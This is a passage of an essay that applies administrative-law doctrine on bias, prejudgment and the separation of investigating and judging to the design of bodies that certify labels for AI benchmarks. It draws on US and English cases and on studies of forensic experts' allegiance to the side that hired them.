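### Prejudgment in single cases and in general rules

The Federal Trade Commission spent years investigating how cement companies set delivered prices and reported to Congress and the President. Its members testified on the subject, and some had said they thought the pricing system was illegal. When the Commission later brought a complaint, the companies asked its members to step aside. The Supreme Court refused in *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), even assuming that every commissioner held that opinion. The Court repeated its reasoning in *Withrow*: the commissioners' earlier views did not prove that their minds were "irrevocably closed", and the companies had been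 free to produce evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Judges may also have earlier views of a case, since they sometimes try the same one twice.

A federal appeals court was stricter in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970). The Commission had accused the school of misleading advertising, partly for suggesting that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. A hearing examiner dismissed the charges, and the Commission's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. While that appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech criticising newspapers for the advertisements they accepted. One of his examples was an offer to make readers airline hostesses through charm school.

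The commissioners then ruled against the school on some of the charges. The appeals court cancelled the ruling and told them to decide again without Dixon. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had to some extent judged the facts of this case before hearing it. Removing his vote was not enough, because nobody can measure how much one member influences the others.

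The cement commissioners had held an opinion about an industry-wide practice. Dixon had spoken publicly about something very close to the disputed facts he was due to decide, and could not easily have changed his mind afterwards.

The same court applied a much looser test to a general rule in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). The Commission had proposed restrictions on television advertising aimed at children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already condemned such advertising in speeches, letters and interviews. A trial judge disqualified him under the *Cinderella* test. The appeals court reversed, holding that a commissioner must leave a rulemaking only if there is clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Judge Tamm, who wrote the appeal opinions in both cases, reasoned that policymakers have to discuss policy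 and form views on it. The facts at issue were also mostly legislative facts, in Davis's sense.

Financial interest gets similar treatment. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), an optometrist objected to the makeup of the Texas board that regulated him. The U.S. Supreme Court said he had a right to an impartial hearing in any disciplinary case against him. The board had brought no such case, so his challenge failed, and *Gibson* did not support it.

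Suppose a pharmacologist has argued for years that reviewers should discount trials funded by drug makers. She can help write a labelling rule on how much weight such trials deserve. But if she has also called one company's trial fraudulent, she should not decide a dispute over a label that depends on that trial.

But the looser standard is risky for labelling rules, because a closed mind is hard to prove and the people affected have no vote. A certifying body should therefore have people with strong opinions write rules with people who disagree with them.

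### Apparent bias in England

English law treats money more strictly. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had upheld orders in favour of a canal company in which he owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares. The House of Lords set his decision aside, though it accepted that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him. A judge with a financial interest in the outcome is still disqualified automatically, without any inquiry into how much that interest might sway the judge.

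For most other connections, English courts use the test of apparent bias from *Porter v. Magill* (2001), which is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. John Magill was the auditor of Westminster City Council in London, whose leaders, including Shirley Porter, had sold council homes in closely fought wards to gain votes. In 1994 he announced provisional findings against them at a press conference, and more than two years later he held them liable for about £31 million. The House of Lords thought the press conference unwise but decided that an observer who knew how Magill had conducted the whole investigation would not see a real possibility of bias.

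Magill's announcement resembled Dixon's speech, but Magill had described his findings as provisional and then heard the other side. A certifier can do the same by marking draft labels as drafts and inviting evidence against them. The English test also supports publishing certifiers' interests, because outsiders need that information to be informed observers.

### When everyone qualified has a conflict

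Under the rule of necessity, a conflicted judge may act if nobody else can. In *Dimes*, the judges who advised the House of Lords considered the Lord Chancellor's signature on an order valid because the case could not reach the Lords without it. In *United States v. Will* (1980), every federal judge had the same stake in whether Congress could cancel their pay rises, so the Supreme Court ruled on the question. Taft mentioned the principle in *Tumey* but did not apply it, because other officials could have tried the case.

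The rule is useful in AI because many of the people who can judge a technical claim about how the largest models behave work for developers or own shares in them. A certifying body should first search more widely for experts without such conflicts, including abroad and in neighbouring fields. If it still finds nobody, it can appoint people whose conflicts would bias them in opposite directions, disclose those conflicts beside the label, and set an early date for review.

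Necessity makes a conflicted decision permissible but not more reliable. Courts accept this because leaving a case undecided may deny somebody a remedy. A certifier can usually leave a claim undecided without similar harm, by keeping it out of training and scoring until someone better placed is available, so it should invoke necessity much less often than courts do.

### An experiment with hired experts

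All these rules are based on the assumption that a person's position can affect their judgement even when they mean to be fair. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this assumption on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for courts. The researchers trained 118 of these experts on two rating scales, and 108 returned weeks later for what they believed was ordinary paid consulting.

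Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog account of the experiment, describes his script. He told the prosecution group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend, and the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that there would be more work. The experts then scored the same offenders from identical files and were paid $100 a file.

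One of the scales, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits from 0 to 40. Scoring it requires a good deal of interpretation, for example about whether somebody is superficially charming. On each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. Some experts also scored a fourth offender who had very few psychopathic traits, which left less room for the two sides to differ.

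The two groups' average scores were up to 0.85 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would, at that gap, score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected with no gap. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that, across every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary error would have produced such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent.

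The Static-99R, the other scale, leaves less to interpretation and showed a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Scores also varied widely within each side. In one case, PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and from about 17 to 34 among defence experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed bias.

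Neither experience nor specialty predicted which experts would be swayed. When Murrie and colleagues asked who was most vulnerable, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This seems to support Justice Kennedy's doubts about Benjamin's examination of his own motives.

The design does not separate the effects of the lawyer's partisan talk, the hint of future work, and simply knowing the employer. Later results are less clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as experts for the defence, the prosecution side or the court in a child abuse case. Their final ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly, though those working for the defence put more emphasis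 on evidence that undermined the witness than those on the prosecution side. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing sides produced no allegiance. Participants in the 2026 study worked online for course credit or a voucher worth a few euros, and knew they were in a study, so the pull towards one side was probably weaker than in Murrie's experiment.

### Labellers who know whose model they are judging

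A labeller who knows which developer's model produced an answer, and who hopes for more work from that developer, resembles Murrie's experts. The evidence comes from courts, so the effect may differ in size for labellers. Even a small bias can matter. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 depend on a labeller's judgement. If allegiance changes ten of those verdicts in the developer's favour, the model's score rises by one percentage point, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

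Hiring more labellers does not remove a lean they all share. If each labeller makes independent random errors with standard deviation *σ* and all of them share a lean *b*, averaging *n* labellers reduces the random error to *σ*/√*n* but leaves the lean at *b*. With *σ* = 5 and *b* = 1.5, averaging 25 labellers reduces the random error to 1, but the lean is still 1.5. Telling people to be careful may not help either. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare the evidence with several hypotheses in a table, a method meant to counter bias, and found no significant improvement.

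The better remedy is to keep labellers from learning whose model their labels will affect. For an answer key, the certifier can settle every claim before anyone collects the models' answers. For long answers graded afterwards, staff can remove the names and mix answers from several developers. A model's style may still reveal which model it is, and editing cannot hide who benefits from a claim about a developer's own safety record. The gap between the two scales suggests concentrating this effort on labels that require interpretation, since a labeller copying a figure from a named table has little room to favour anyone.

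### Five invented certifiers

Imagine a benchmark that compares models from two developers, Alder and Birch. The five people below have applied to certify its labels.

| Certifier | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's employee | Fixed salary, some Alder shares | Disqualified from every label |
| Contractor | Earns 60 per cent of its income from Alder; contract ends in three months | Disqualified while Alder controls renewal |
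| Rival's shareholder | Owns $40,000 of Birch shares | Disqualified while she holds them |
| Academic | Has published a finding that moderate minimum wages cost few jobs | Qualified, except for labels that rest on her own work |
| Former employee | Left Alder a year ago, after working on its truthfulness training; owns no shares | Disqualified for a waiting period, and permanently from labels she worked on |

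Alder's employee fails because of his shares, and he would still fail if he sold them. Like the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville*, he has duties to an institution that gains from one outcome. *Dugan* does not help his case, because Alder can promote or dismiss him, while the mayor of Xenia faced no such pressure from the people who benefited from fines. The remedy is to have someone outside Alder decide the label. The employee can still supply documents, explain what the output of Alder's model meant and argue for a label.

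The contractor's fee does not depend on its decision, unlike the $12 payment in *Tumey*. Its position is closer to Benjamin's, because most of its income comes from the company whose model it will judge. Like Murrie's experts, it also has a future contract to consider. Someone other than Alder should decide whether to renew the contract, based on checks of the contractor's accuracy, and the contractor's staff should not know whose answers they are grading. Until both changes are in place, the contractor can collect evidence but should not give final verdicts.

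The shareholder would profit if Alder did badly and investors moved to Birch. If a poor result for Alder raised Birch's share price by 1 per cent, she would gain $400. English law would disqualify her without that calculation, and a certifying body should do the same, because the calculation is speculative and she can easily sell the shares and then serve. If she instead held $40,000 in a broad index fund with 3 per cent in Birch, the same rise would be worth $12 to her, and the fund would probably hold Alder too. The mayor also received $12 for convicting Tumey, but he was certain of his money and received it in case after case. Her gain from the fund is closer to the interests that the U.S. Supreme Court has called "too remote and insubstantial" to matter.

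Excluding the academic would deprive the body of knowledge it needs. Her paper expresses a general opinion, like the cement commissioners' view of pricing, and she can help write labelling rules for economics. Jaffe was in a similar position on the Yang–Mills committee. He had written the description of the problem, which qualified him to judge a proof but did not commit him to accepting it. The academic should step aside when a label depends on whether her own paper is right, or when she has already announced what a disputed label should be. For other claims about the minimum wage, the body should pair her with an economist who has published the opposite finding.

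The body should invite both economists instead of relying on volunteers. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9 per cent would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but never from the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any party. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. A panel of volunteers can therefore favour one side before anyone pays or instructs it.

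The former employee may feel loyal to Alder or resent it, and a test based on her position covers both. She also helped make some of the labels she would now review, and that conflict does not fade with time. In *Caperton*, the U.S. Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a judge had questioned two witnesses in secret, charged them and then tried them. The Court had set aside the convictions because he could not free himself from what he had learnt in the secret session. She should stay away permanently from labels and rules she worked on at Alder. For other labels and rules, the body has to choose a waiting period, since none of these cases sets one. During that period, she can certify labels for tests that include no models from Alder or its direct competitors.

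## Separating those who write, investigate, train and judge

Excluding people with conflicts of interest doesn't settle how to divide the work among everyone else. A labeller who owns no shares and has published no opinion may spend two days collecting evidence that a claim is false, and then have to decide whether it is. American lawyers have argued about such arrangements since the 1930s, and much of the argument is about the source of the bias. If the bias comes from investigating the claim, a colleague who took no part in the investigation can judge it fairly, but if it comes from belonging to an organisation that wants a particular result, the judge has to be an outsider.

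### The reports of 1937 and 1941

In 1937 a committee advising President Roosevelt complained that independent commissions required the same men to prosecute and to judge. Their decisions, it wrote, were suspected of being "rationalizations of the preliminary findings" that the commission, as prosecutor, had presented to itself. The committee wanted to divide each commission into an administrative section, which would make rules and investigate, and a judicial section, which would decide cases on the record it received.

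Congress passed a rigid reform bill in 1940, but Roosevelt vetoed it because he was waiting for a second committee, under the Attorney General, to report. That committee agreed in 1941 that nobody should investigate or argue a case and then decide it, but its members disagreed about the remedy. Shulman (1981), in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*, recounts that a minority wanted one agency to make rules and another to decide cases, on the model of the Internal Revenue Service and the Tax Court. The majority thought this would cost too much and duplicate work. It saw the problem as personal and psychological, in that someone who has worked hard on one side of a case can no longer judge it dispassionately and may fill gaps in the evidence with things learnt in private. It therefore thought it would be enough to keep that person away from the decision.

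Congress followed the majority in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still sets the basic procedures of most federal agencies. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act applied to deportation hearings. The immigration service had arrested a Chinese sailor for overstaying his shore leave. The inspector who presided at his hearing had not investigated him, but did investigate similar cases. Because no other official was there to prosecute, the inspector also had to question the witnesses, present the evidence for deportation and propose a decision. The Court held that the hearing did not comply with the Act.

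Justice Jackson pointed out that an inspector who hears a colleague's case today may investigate a case that colleague hears tomorrow. He quoted a Labor Department committee that had considered it too weak a safeguard to have different inspectors investigate and hear each case, because people who do both jobs come to share a viewpoint. The government objected to the expense, but Jackson answered that Congress had already decided fairness was worth it. Within months, Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act.

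### What section 554(d) requires

The main rule on separation is section 554(d), which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces in full. It covers disputes that another statute requires an agency to decide on the record after a hearing, and it has four parts.

1. The official who hears the evidence must also write the first decision or recommend one, unless that official becomes unavailable.
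2. That official may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part.
3. Nobody who investigates or prosecutes for the agency may supervise or direct that official.
4. Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help to decide it, or advise on the decision, in that case or a factually related one. They may speak only in public, as witnesses or as counsel.

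The fourth part still applies on appeal. A lawyer who argued the Federal Trade Commission's case before an administrative law judge may not privately advise the commissioners on how to rule.

The commissioners themselves are exempt because Section 554(d) does not apply to "the agency" or to members of the body that heads it, so they may vote to bring a complaint and later judge it. Freedman (1970), in *Administrative Procedure and the Control of Foreign Direct Investment*, discusses an example in which this exemption depended on who counted as the agency. The Secretary of Commerce had delegated a programme limiting American investment abroad to the director of a new office, and only one of them could lawfully combine the functions. Freedman interpreted the legislative history to mean that the agency was whoever had real power to take final and binding action, regardless of title. By that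 test, a chief executive who can overrule any of a labelling body's verdicts is its certifier, whatever its charter says, and should stay out of evidence gathering.

A second exemption covers applications for initial licences. Congress thought these resembled rulemaking because they usually turn on policy and general facts, and no one is accused of anything. Shulman notes that the Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless told agencies not to rely on the exemption when a licensing case was accusatory and involved sharply disputed facts. A third exemption, for the rates and practices of public utilities, rests on a similar view of rate-setting.

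When a claim is first labelled, a certifier can reasonably ask the evidence gatherer what a document means or where else to look, because no developer has yet lost points over the label. This stage is much like granting an initial licence. A dispute that begins after a model has scored badly is closer to an accusation, so private conversations about the label should stop and the evidence gatherer should answer questions on the record.

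The Act also exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. The equivalent in labelling is deciding claims that a computation or an agreed record can settle. One person can do most of the work on these claims, and someone else can recheck a sample.

### Private contacts

In 1976 Congress added section 557(d), which bans private contacts between decision-makers and outsiders and appears in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*. An interested person outside the agency may not communicate privately about the merits of a case with anyone likely to help decide it, and the ban applies in both directions. This ban does not exempt agency heads.

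The recipient of a forbidden message must put it and any reply on the public record. For a conversation, the recipient must write a memorandum of what each person said. A party that knowingly broke the rule may have to show why it should not lose the case as a result. The ban starts no later than the notice of a hearing, and earlier for anyone who knows the notice is coming.

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers in the previous section, learns that a certifier is reviewing a label that lowered its model's score by a point. Alder's research director emails the certifier an unpublished study, then calls to explain it. The certifier should publish the study and a note of the call so that Birch and anyone else can respond. The study may well be right, and discarding it would make the label worse.

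The American scheme's separate rules for insiders and outsiders would fail in AI, because when a developer runs its own labelling team, the people training the model are insiders. A labelling body should treat anyone who works on a model under test as an outsider, whoever employs them.

### *Withrow* and *Williams*

The Constitution requires less separation than the Act does. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, a Wisconsin board of practising physicians investigated Dr Duane Larkin on suspicion of practising under another name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. The board held a closed investigative hearing, which his lawyer attended, and then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal court stopped the second hearing because the board would be judging charges from its own investigation.

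The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice White presumed that officials who judge are honest. He compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later tries the suspect. Finding enough evidence for a charge is different from finding the charge true, so the board could still clear Larkin without admitting a mistake. White allowed that special facts might make the risk of unfairness intolerable in another case. During the litigation, the board had already begun assigning each new case to one member to investigate and keeping the others out of the investigation.

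Forty-one years later, the Court reached the opposite result for a judge. During Terrance Williams's trial for a 1984 murder, the district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille, wrote a one-line note approving a request to seek the death penalty. In 2012 a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence, and it ordered a new sentencing hearing. Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania, refused to step aside and joined the decision that restored the death sentence.

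In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Castille had violated due process, because a judge may not hear a case after having significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision about it. Justice Kennedy feared that such a judge might be "psychologically wedded" to the earlier position, and he thought this danger remained even after decades had passed and when other prosecutors had been involved. He took the phrase from *Withrow*, where White had used it to describe a danger that White did not think serious enough in Larkin's case.

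Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* that *Williams* should replace *Withrow* in deciding whether commissioners who voted to bring charges may judge the case. He thinks they should not, because the vote gave them a meaningful part in the accusation. He doesn't claim that an agency must stop both bringing and judging cases. Given commissioner turnover and the SEC's quorum rules, he thinks the SEC could disqualify individuals and still review nearly all of its judges' decisions. However, *Williams* did not mention agencies, and *Withrow* remains the law for them.

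The two rulings are easier to reconcile if one asks how far the earlier decision committed the person who made it. Larkin's board had found only that there was a case to answer, while Castille had chosen the outcome his office would seek. A staff member who flags a label as doubtful is in a position like the board's. A question writer who has recorded the intended answer is closer to Castille, and will find it harder to conclude that the question was bad.

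### Bias from the work and bias from belonging

Redish and McCall think that *Withrow* was wrong from the start. In *Tumey*, the Court had refused to rely on the honour of individual mayors, yet in *Withrow* it presumed that administrators were honest. Redish and McCall see no reason to trust administrators more than judges. They base their account on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions that one already favours. Even people acting in good faith can look harder for evidence that supports their side and give it more weight.

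Redish and McCall see two problems with letting commissioners judge cases. A commissioner who approved a complaint has already read the evidence as an accuser. Even one who did not is attached to the agency, which is a party to the case. Section 554(d) partly addresses the first problem, at least for staff, but does not address the second. Redish and McCall would therefore make administrative law judges employees of the federal government as a whole and give courts more power to review agency decisions.

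Murrie's experiment somewhat supports the second concern, because the forensic experts had investigated nothing and had no earlier decision to defend. The 1941 majority's view that bias comes from doing the work can't explain why they were biased. But a salaried official in a separate hearing office may feel much less pressure than experts who hoped for more business from a lawyer.

Defenders of combined agencies argue that the people who know most about a case are often the ones who worked on it. Shulman describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, cut its commissioners off from all of its staff in licensing cases, although the Act did not require it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission called these rules unnecessarily stringent, and its chief counsel partly blamed them for strained communication inside the agency.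 A second inquiry found that they isolated the commissioners from the employees with the most safety expertise. These criticisms concerned how the agency worked and did not blame the rules for the accident.

For some first-time water permits, the Environmental Protection Agency instead appointed a panel of staff experts who questioned witnesses and weighed the evidence without arguing for either side. The panel could then advise the head of the agency in private. When the agency used neutral staff in a hearing on the Seabrook nuclear plant, an environmental group sued and lost, arguing that the staff should have fought for the environment.

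So the need for expertise justifies letting certifiers consult specialists, but not the ones who built the case for a label. A certifier puzzled by a clinical trial can ask a statistician who has not worked on that claim. If the only person who understands the trial is the one who gathered the evidence, that person can explain it in writing so that others can check the explanation. This takes a little time, but it avoids the isolation that the nuclear commissioners brought on themselves.

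### Whether in-house judges favour their agency

The best-known attempt to measure the effect concerns the SEC. A 2010 law let the agency bring many more cases before its own administrative law judges instead of in court. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that from October 2010 to March 2015 the SEC won against 90 per cent of defendants before those judges and 69 per cent in federal court. It also reported that the SEC's commissioners sided with the agency in about 95 per cent of appeals.

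Legal scholars David Zaring and Urska Velikonja objected that the SEC chooses where to bring each case. Many of the in-house cases were simple, such as those to suspend someone a court had already found liable. Velikonja examined the SEC's record and found no robust relationship between the forum and the outcome.

Case selection alone could produce the *Journal*'s two figures, even if in-house and court judges were equally impartial. Suppose the SEC wins 95 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones, whoever the judge is. If 86 per cent of its in-house cases are easy, it will win about 90 per cent of them. If 26 per cent of its court cases are easy, it will win about 69 per cent of those.

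The objection removes the evidence for bias, but it doesn't show that the judges were fair, because the mix of cases could also hide bias. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, which sent such cases to court for a reason unrelated to win rates. A labelling body can get a clearer answer than the SEC's critics did by randomly assigning disputed labels to its own staff or to outside certifiers and comparing the verdicts.

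### One agency to prosecute and another to judge

In 1970 Congress tried the arrangement that the 1941 minority had wanted. The Secretary of Labor writes workplace-safety standards, inspects workplaces and cites employers who break the rules. A separate three-member body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, hears the employers' challenges. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cuyahoga Valley Railway Company v. United Transportation Union* (1985), Congress created the commission so that the Secretary would not both prosecute and judge. The separation also limits the commission, which in that case had tried to review the Secretary's decision to drop a citation against a railway. The Court held that the commission, as a neutral arbiter, had no such power.

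Dividing the jobs created a new problem, because two bodies could now read the same rule differently. The Secretary cited a steel company because its employees' respirators fitted too loosely. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, the commission cancelled the citation because it decided that the regulation named there did not cover fit. An appeals court found the regulation ambiguous and deferred to the commission. Other appeals courts had deferred to the Secretary in similar conflicts, so the meaning of a safety rule could depend on where the employer was.

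In 1991, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* that if the Secretary's and the commission's readings of a regulation are both reasonable, courts should follow the Secretary, who wrote it. The Secretary knows what the regulation was meant to achieve and sees far more workplaces than the commission, which sees only contested cases. The Court has since told judges to try harder to resolve an ambiguity themselves before deferring.

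Labelling rules are just as open to two readings. One example is a rule that medical claims are unsettled when the main reviews disagree. Its writers may have meant reviews from the past five years, while certifiers in another organisation also count older ones. The certifiers would then mark some claims as unsettled that the writers considered settled, and a model could learn unintended doubt about them. *Martin* suggests sending the question of which reviews count back to the rule's writers. They should answer it for the whole class of claims, in public, and without knowing whose score depends on the answer.

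A separate judging body can also stop functioning because it has too few members. By March 2025, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission had lacked a quorum for nearly two years and could not decide appeals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Its last member's term ended that April. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reported that employers don't have to pay fines or make safety changes while cases wait. The Senate confirmed one new member that October, according to Young and Joyce's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2025), but a quorum requires two. The commission's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026) lists 36 cases pending at the start of the month and the same 36 at the end.

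After the government fired a member of the equivalent body for mines in May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the body would also lose its quorum in August, when two other members' terms expired.

An outside appeals panel for labels therefore needs substitutes who can step in at once. The original label should stay in force during an appeal, with a visible note that it is under appeal. If every appeal suspended the label, a developer could remove an unwelcome question from a benchmark merely by objecting to it, much as an employer can postpone a fine by contesting it.

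There is a compromise between one agency and two. Redish and McCall describe how the Food and Drug Administration handles some penalties. An administrative law judge hears the case, and any appeal goes to a board in the parent department, so the head of the agency decides neither stage. A certifying body could likewise write the rules and issue the first verdicts itself, then send appeals to a panel that a university or professional society appoints.

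### A chart for a labelling body

Seven functions must be assigned: writing questions, writing labelling rules, gathering evidence, giving verdicts, scoring answers, hearing appeals and training models. The chart covers all 21 pairs of functions. "Separate people" means one organisation may perform both functions, but no individual may perform both for the same label or a closely related one.

| | Questions | Rules | Evidence | Verdicts | Scoring | Appeals |
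|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | May combine | | | | | |
| **Evidence** | May combine | May combine | | | | |
| **Verdicts** | Separate people | May combine | Separate people | | | |
| **Scoring** | May combine | May combine | May combine | May combine | | |
| **Appeals** | Separate people | Separate people | Separate people | Separate people | Separate people | |
| **Training** | Separate organisations | Separate organisations | Separate organisations | Separate organisations | Separate organisations | Separate organisations |

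Training differs from the other roles because the developer gains from the result, and it would still gain if another of its departments made the decision. A developer can still submit evidence, criticise a draft rule and appeal, as a party to an agency case can. It may also suggest claims for its own training set, since it knows what its model gets wrong. But it should not write the questions used to compare models, because it could choose ones its own model already answers well.

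The person who judges the answer should not have written the question or gathered the evidence. The question writer expects a particular answer, and the evidence gatherer has spent hours forming a view and may know things that aren't in the file. One person can do both of these jobs, because a good question writer collects sources anyway. Whoever does them should give the judge the evidence on both sides without recommending a verdict.

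The same body may write the rules and decide cases under them, because the respirator dispute showed that coherence between the two is worth protecting. But someone who argues that a labelling rule is slanted, or that the body should not have labelled a claim at all, should get a hearing outside the body. Redish and McCall would accept separation within an agency more readily for ordinary disputes than for challenges to the agency's own authority, since regulators tend to defend their powers.

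People who do any of the first four jobs can also score answers, provided the verdicts are already fixed and the answers don't carry developers' names. Scorers should not hear appeals, because by then they may know which developer would gain.

A body of three people can meet these conditions. One writes questions and gathers evidence, another writes the rules and gives verdicts and scores, and the third hears appeals. The developer and whoever hears challenges to the rules stay outside the body.

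Fixing these roles for a year at a time is better than rotating them from label to label, though small teams will want to rotate. The Wisconsin board did so when it gave each new case to a different investigator. Rotation stops people from judging their own evidence, but it doesn't meet the objection in *Wong Yang Sung*, because two colleagues who take turns checking each other's work have a reason to be lenient. A team too small for fixed roles can at least hide the evidence gatherer's name from the certifier.

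If one copy of a language model gathers the evidence and another gives the verdict, the two have the same blind spots, even if their instructions differ. Copies of a model should therefore count as one person in the chart. A model that belongs to a developer under test should count as that developer.

Having a second person check claims adds only modest work if the body first identifies which claims call for judgement. Suppose that person needs twenty minutes to read the evidence on a claim and reach a verdict. Checking all 1,000 questions in a benchmark would take about 333 hours. If only 100 of them call for judgement, checking those would take about 33 hours.

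## Appointing certifiers and protecting them from dismissal

A certifier who gathers no evidence and trains no models may still give the verdicts a developer wants if the developer can end the appointment. Congress faced a similar problem with agency hearing officers in the 1940s. The Administrative Procedure Act separated their work from the prosecutors' and protected them from dismissal. Court rulings have now put that protection in doubt. They do not bind a private labelling body, but they would shape any public one, and their arguments apply to both.

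### Administrative law judges

The federal government has nearly 1,200 administrative law judges, according to a July brief by the Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026). More than 900 work for the Social Security Administration, mostly on disability claims. The SEC has two, who issued two decisions in 2025.

For decades the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central staffing office, examined and ranked applicants, and an agency usually had to choose from the top three. The judges' pay follows a government-wide scale, and long-standing rules bar the agency from rating their performance or giving them bonuses. The agency must assign cases in rotation as far as practical. It can dismiss a judge or cut a judge's pay only if a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, finds good cause after a hearing.

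Agencies sometimes meet this standard. The Social Security Administration has removed judges for long absences, declining to set hearing dates, ignoring mandatory rules, deciding too few cases and making significant errors at a high rate, none of which is a disagreement with a single verdict.

### *Lucia* and *Jarkesy*

An SEC judge found that Raymond Lucia had given misleading presentations about a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money", fined him $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. The agency's staff had picked that judge. Under the Constitution, only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint lesser "officers", meaning officials who hold a continuing post with significant authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer, so his appointment was invalid. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else,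 because the Court did not expect the first judge to consider the case as if he had never decided it.

Within three weeks, President Trump ended the central examination by executive order. Agencies may now use their own criteria, as long as the judge is licensed to practise law. PRIA's *OPM Backs Off 2020 Judge Hiring Rule Shake-Up* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management proposed detailed rules in 2020, withdrew them in April 2026 and promised new ones. *Lucia* made it clear who is responsible for each appointment and, together with the order, gave agency heads more freedom to choose the people who judge their agencies' cases.

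*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) took away some of these judges' work by sending cases over securities-fraud penalties to juries, but it did not decide whether the judges' job protection was lawful. George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, had argued that the protection was unlawful because it put too many protected officials between the judge and the President. A federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed with him, while another in San Francisco had upheld the protection of Labor Department judges. The Justice Department adopted Jarkesy's position in February 2025, according to JURIST's *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional* (2025).

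### Judges who belong to no agency

More than half of the American states employ hearing judges in a separate office, called a central panel, which lends them to agencies case by case. California set up the first in 1945. In the United Kingdom, government departments had often run and funded the tribunals that heard appeals against their own decisions. The Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 went further than the American states by moving most of these tribunals into a single system under a senior judge.

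| | US administrative law judge | State central-panel judge | UK First-tier Tribunal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The agency's head | Usually the panel's chief judge | An independent commission; a senior judge then appoints |
| Who can dismiss | The agency, if a separate board finds good cause | Varies by state | The Lord Chancellor, with a senior judge's agreement, for inability or misbehaviour |
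| Who can change a decision | The agency's head | The agency in some states, only a court in others | The Upper Tribunal, on points of law |

A central panel would suit labelling well because several developers and benchmark makers could draw certifiers from one pool without any of them controlling a certifier's career. But a California agency can reject a panel judge's proposed decision, and if developers could do the same, the pool's verdicts would be little more than advice. If developers keep that power, the pool should publish the original verdict beside the developer's replacement, with the reasons for both.

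The British system also combines different kinds of expertise. In many disability-benefit appeals, a judge sits with a doctor and a member who has experience of disability. A labelling panel could likewise include both a subject specialist and someone practised in weighing evidence.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, the President may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional.

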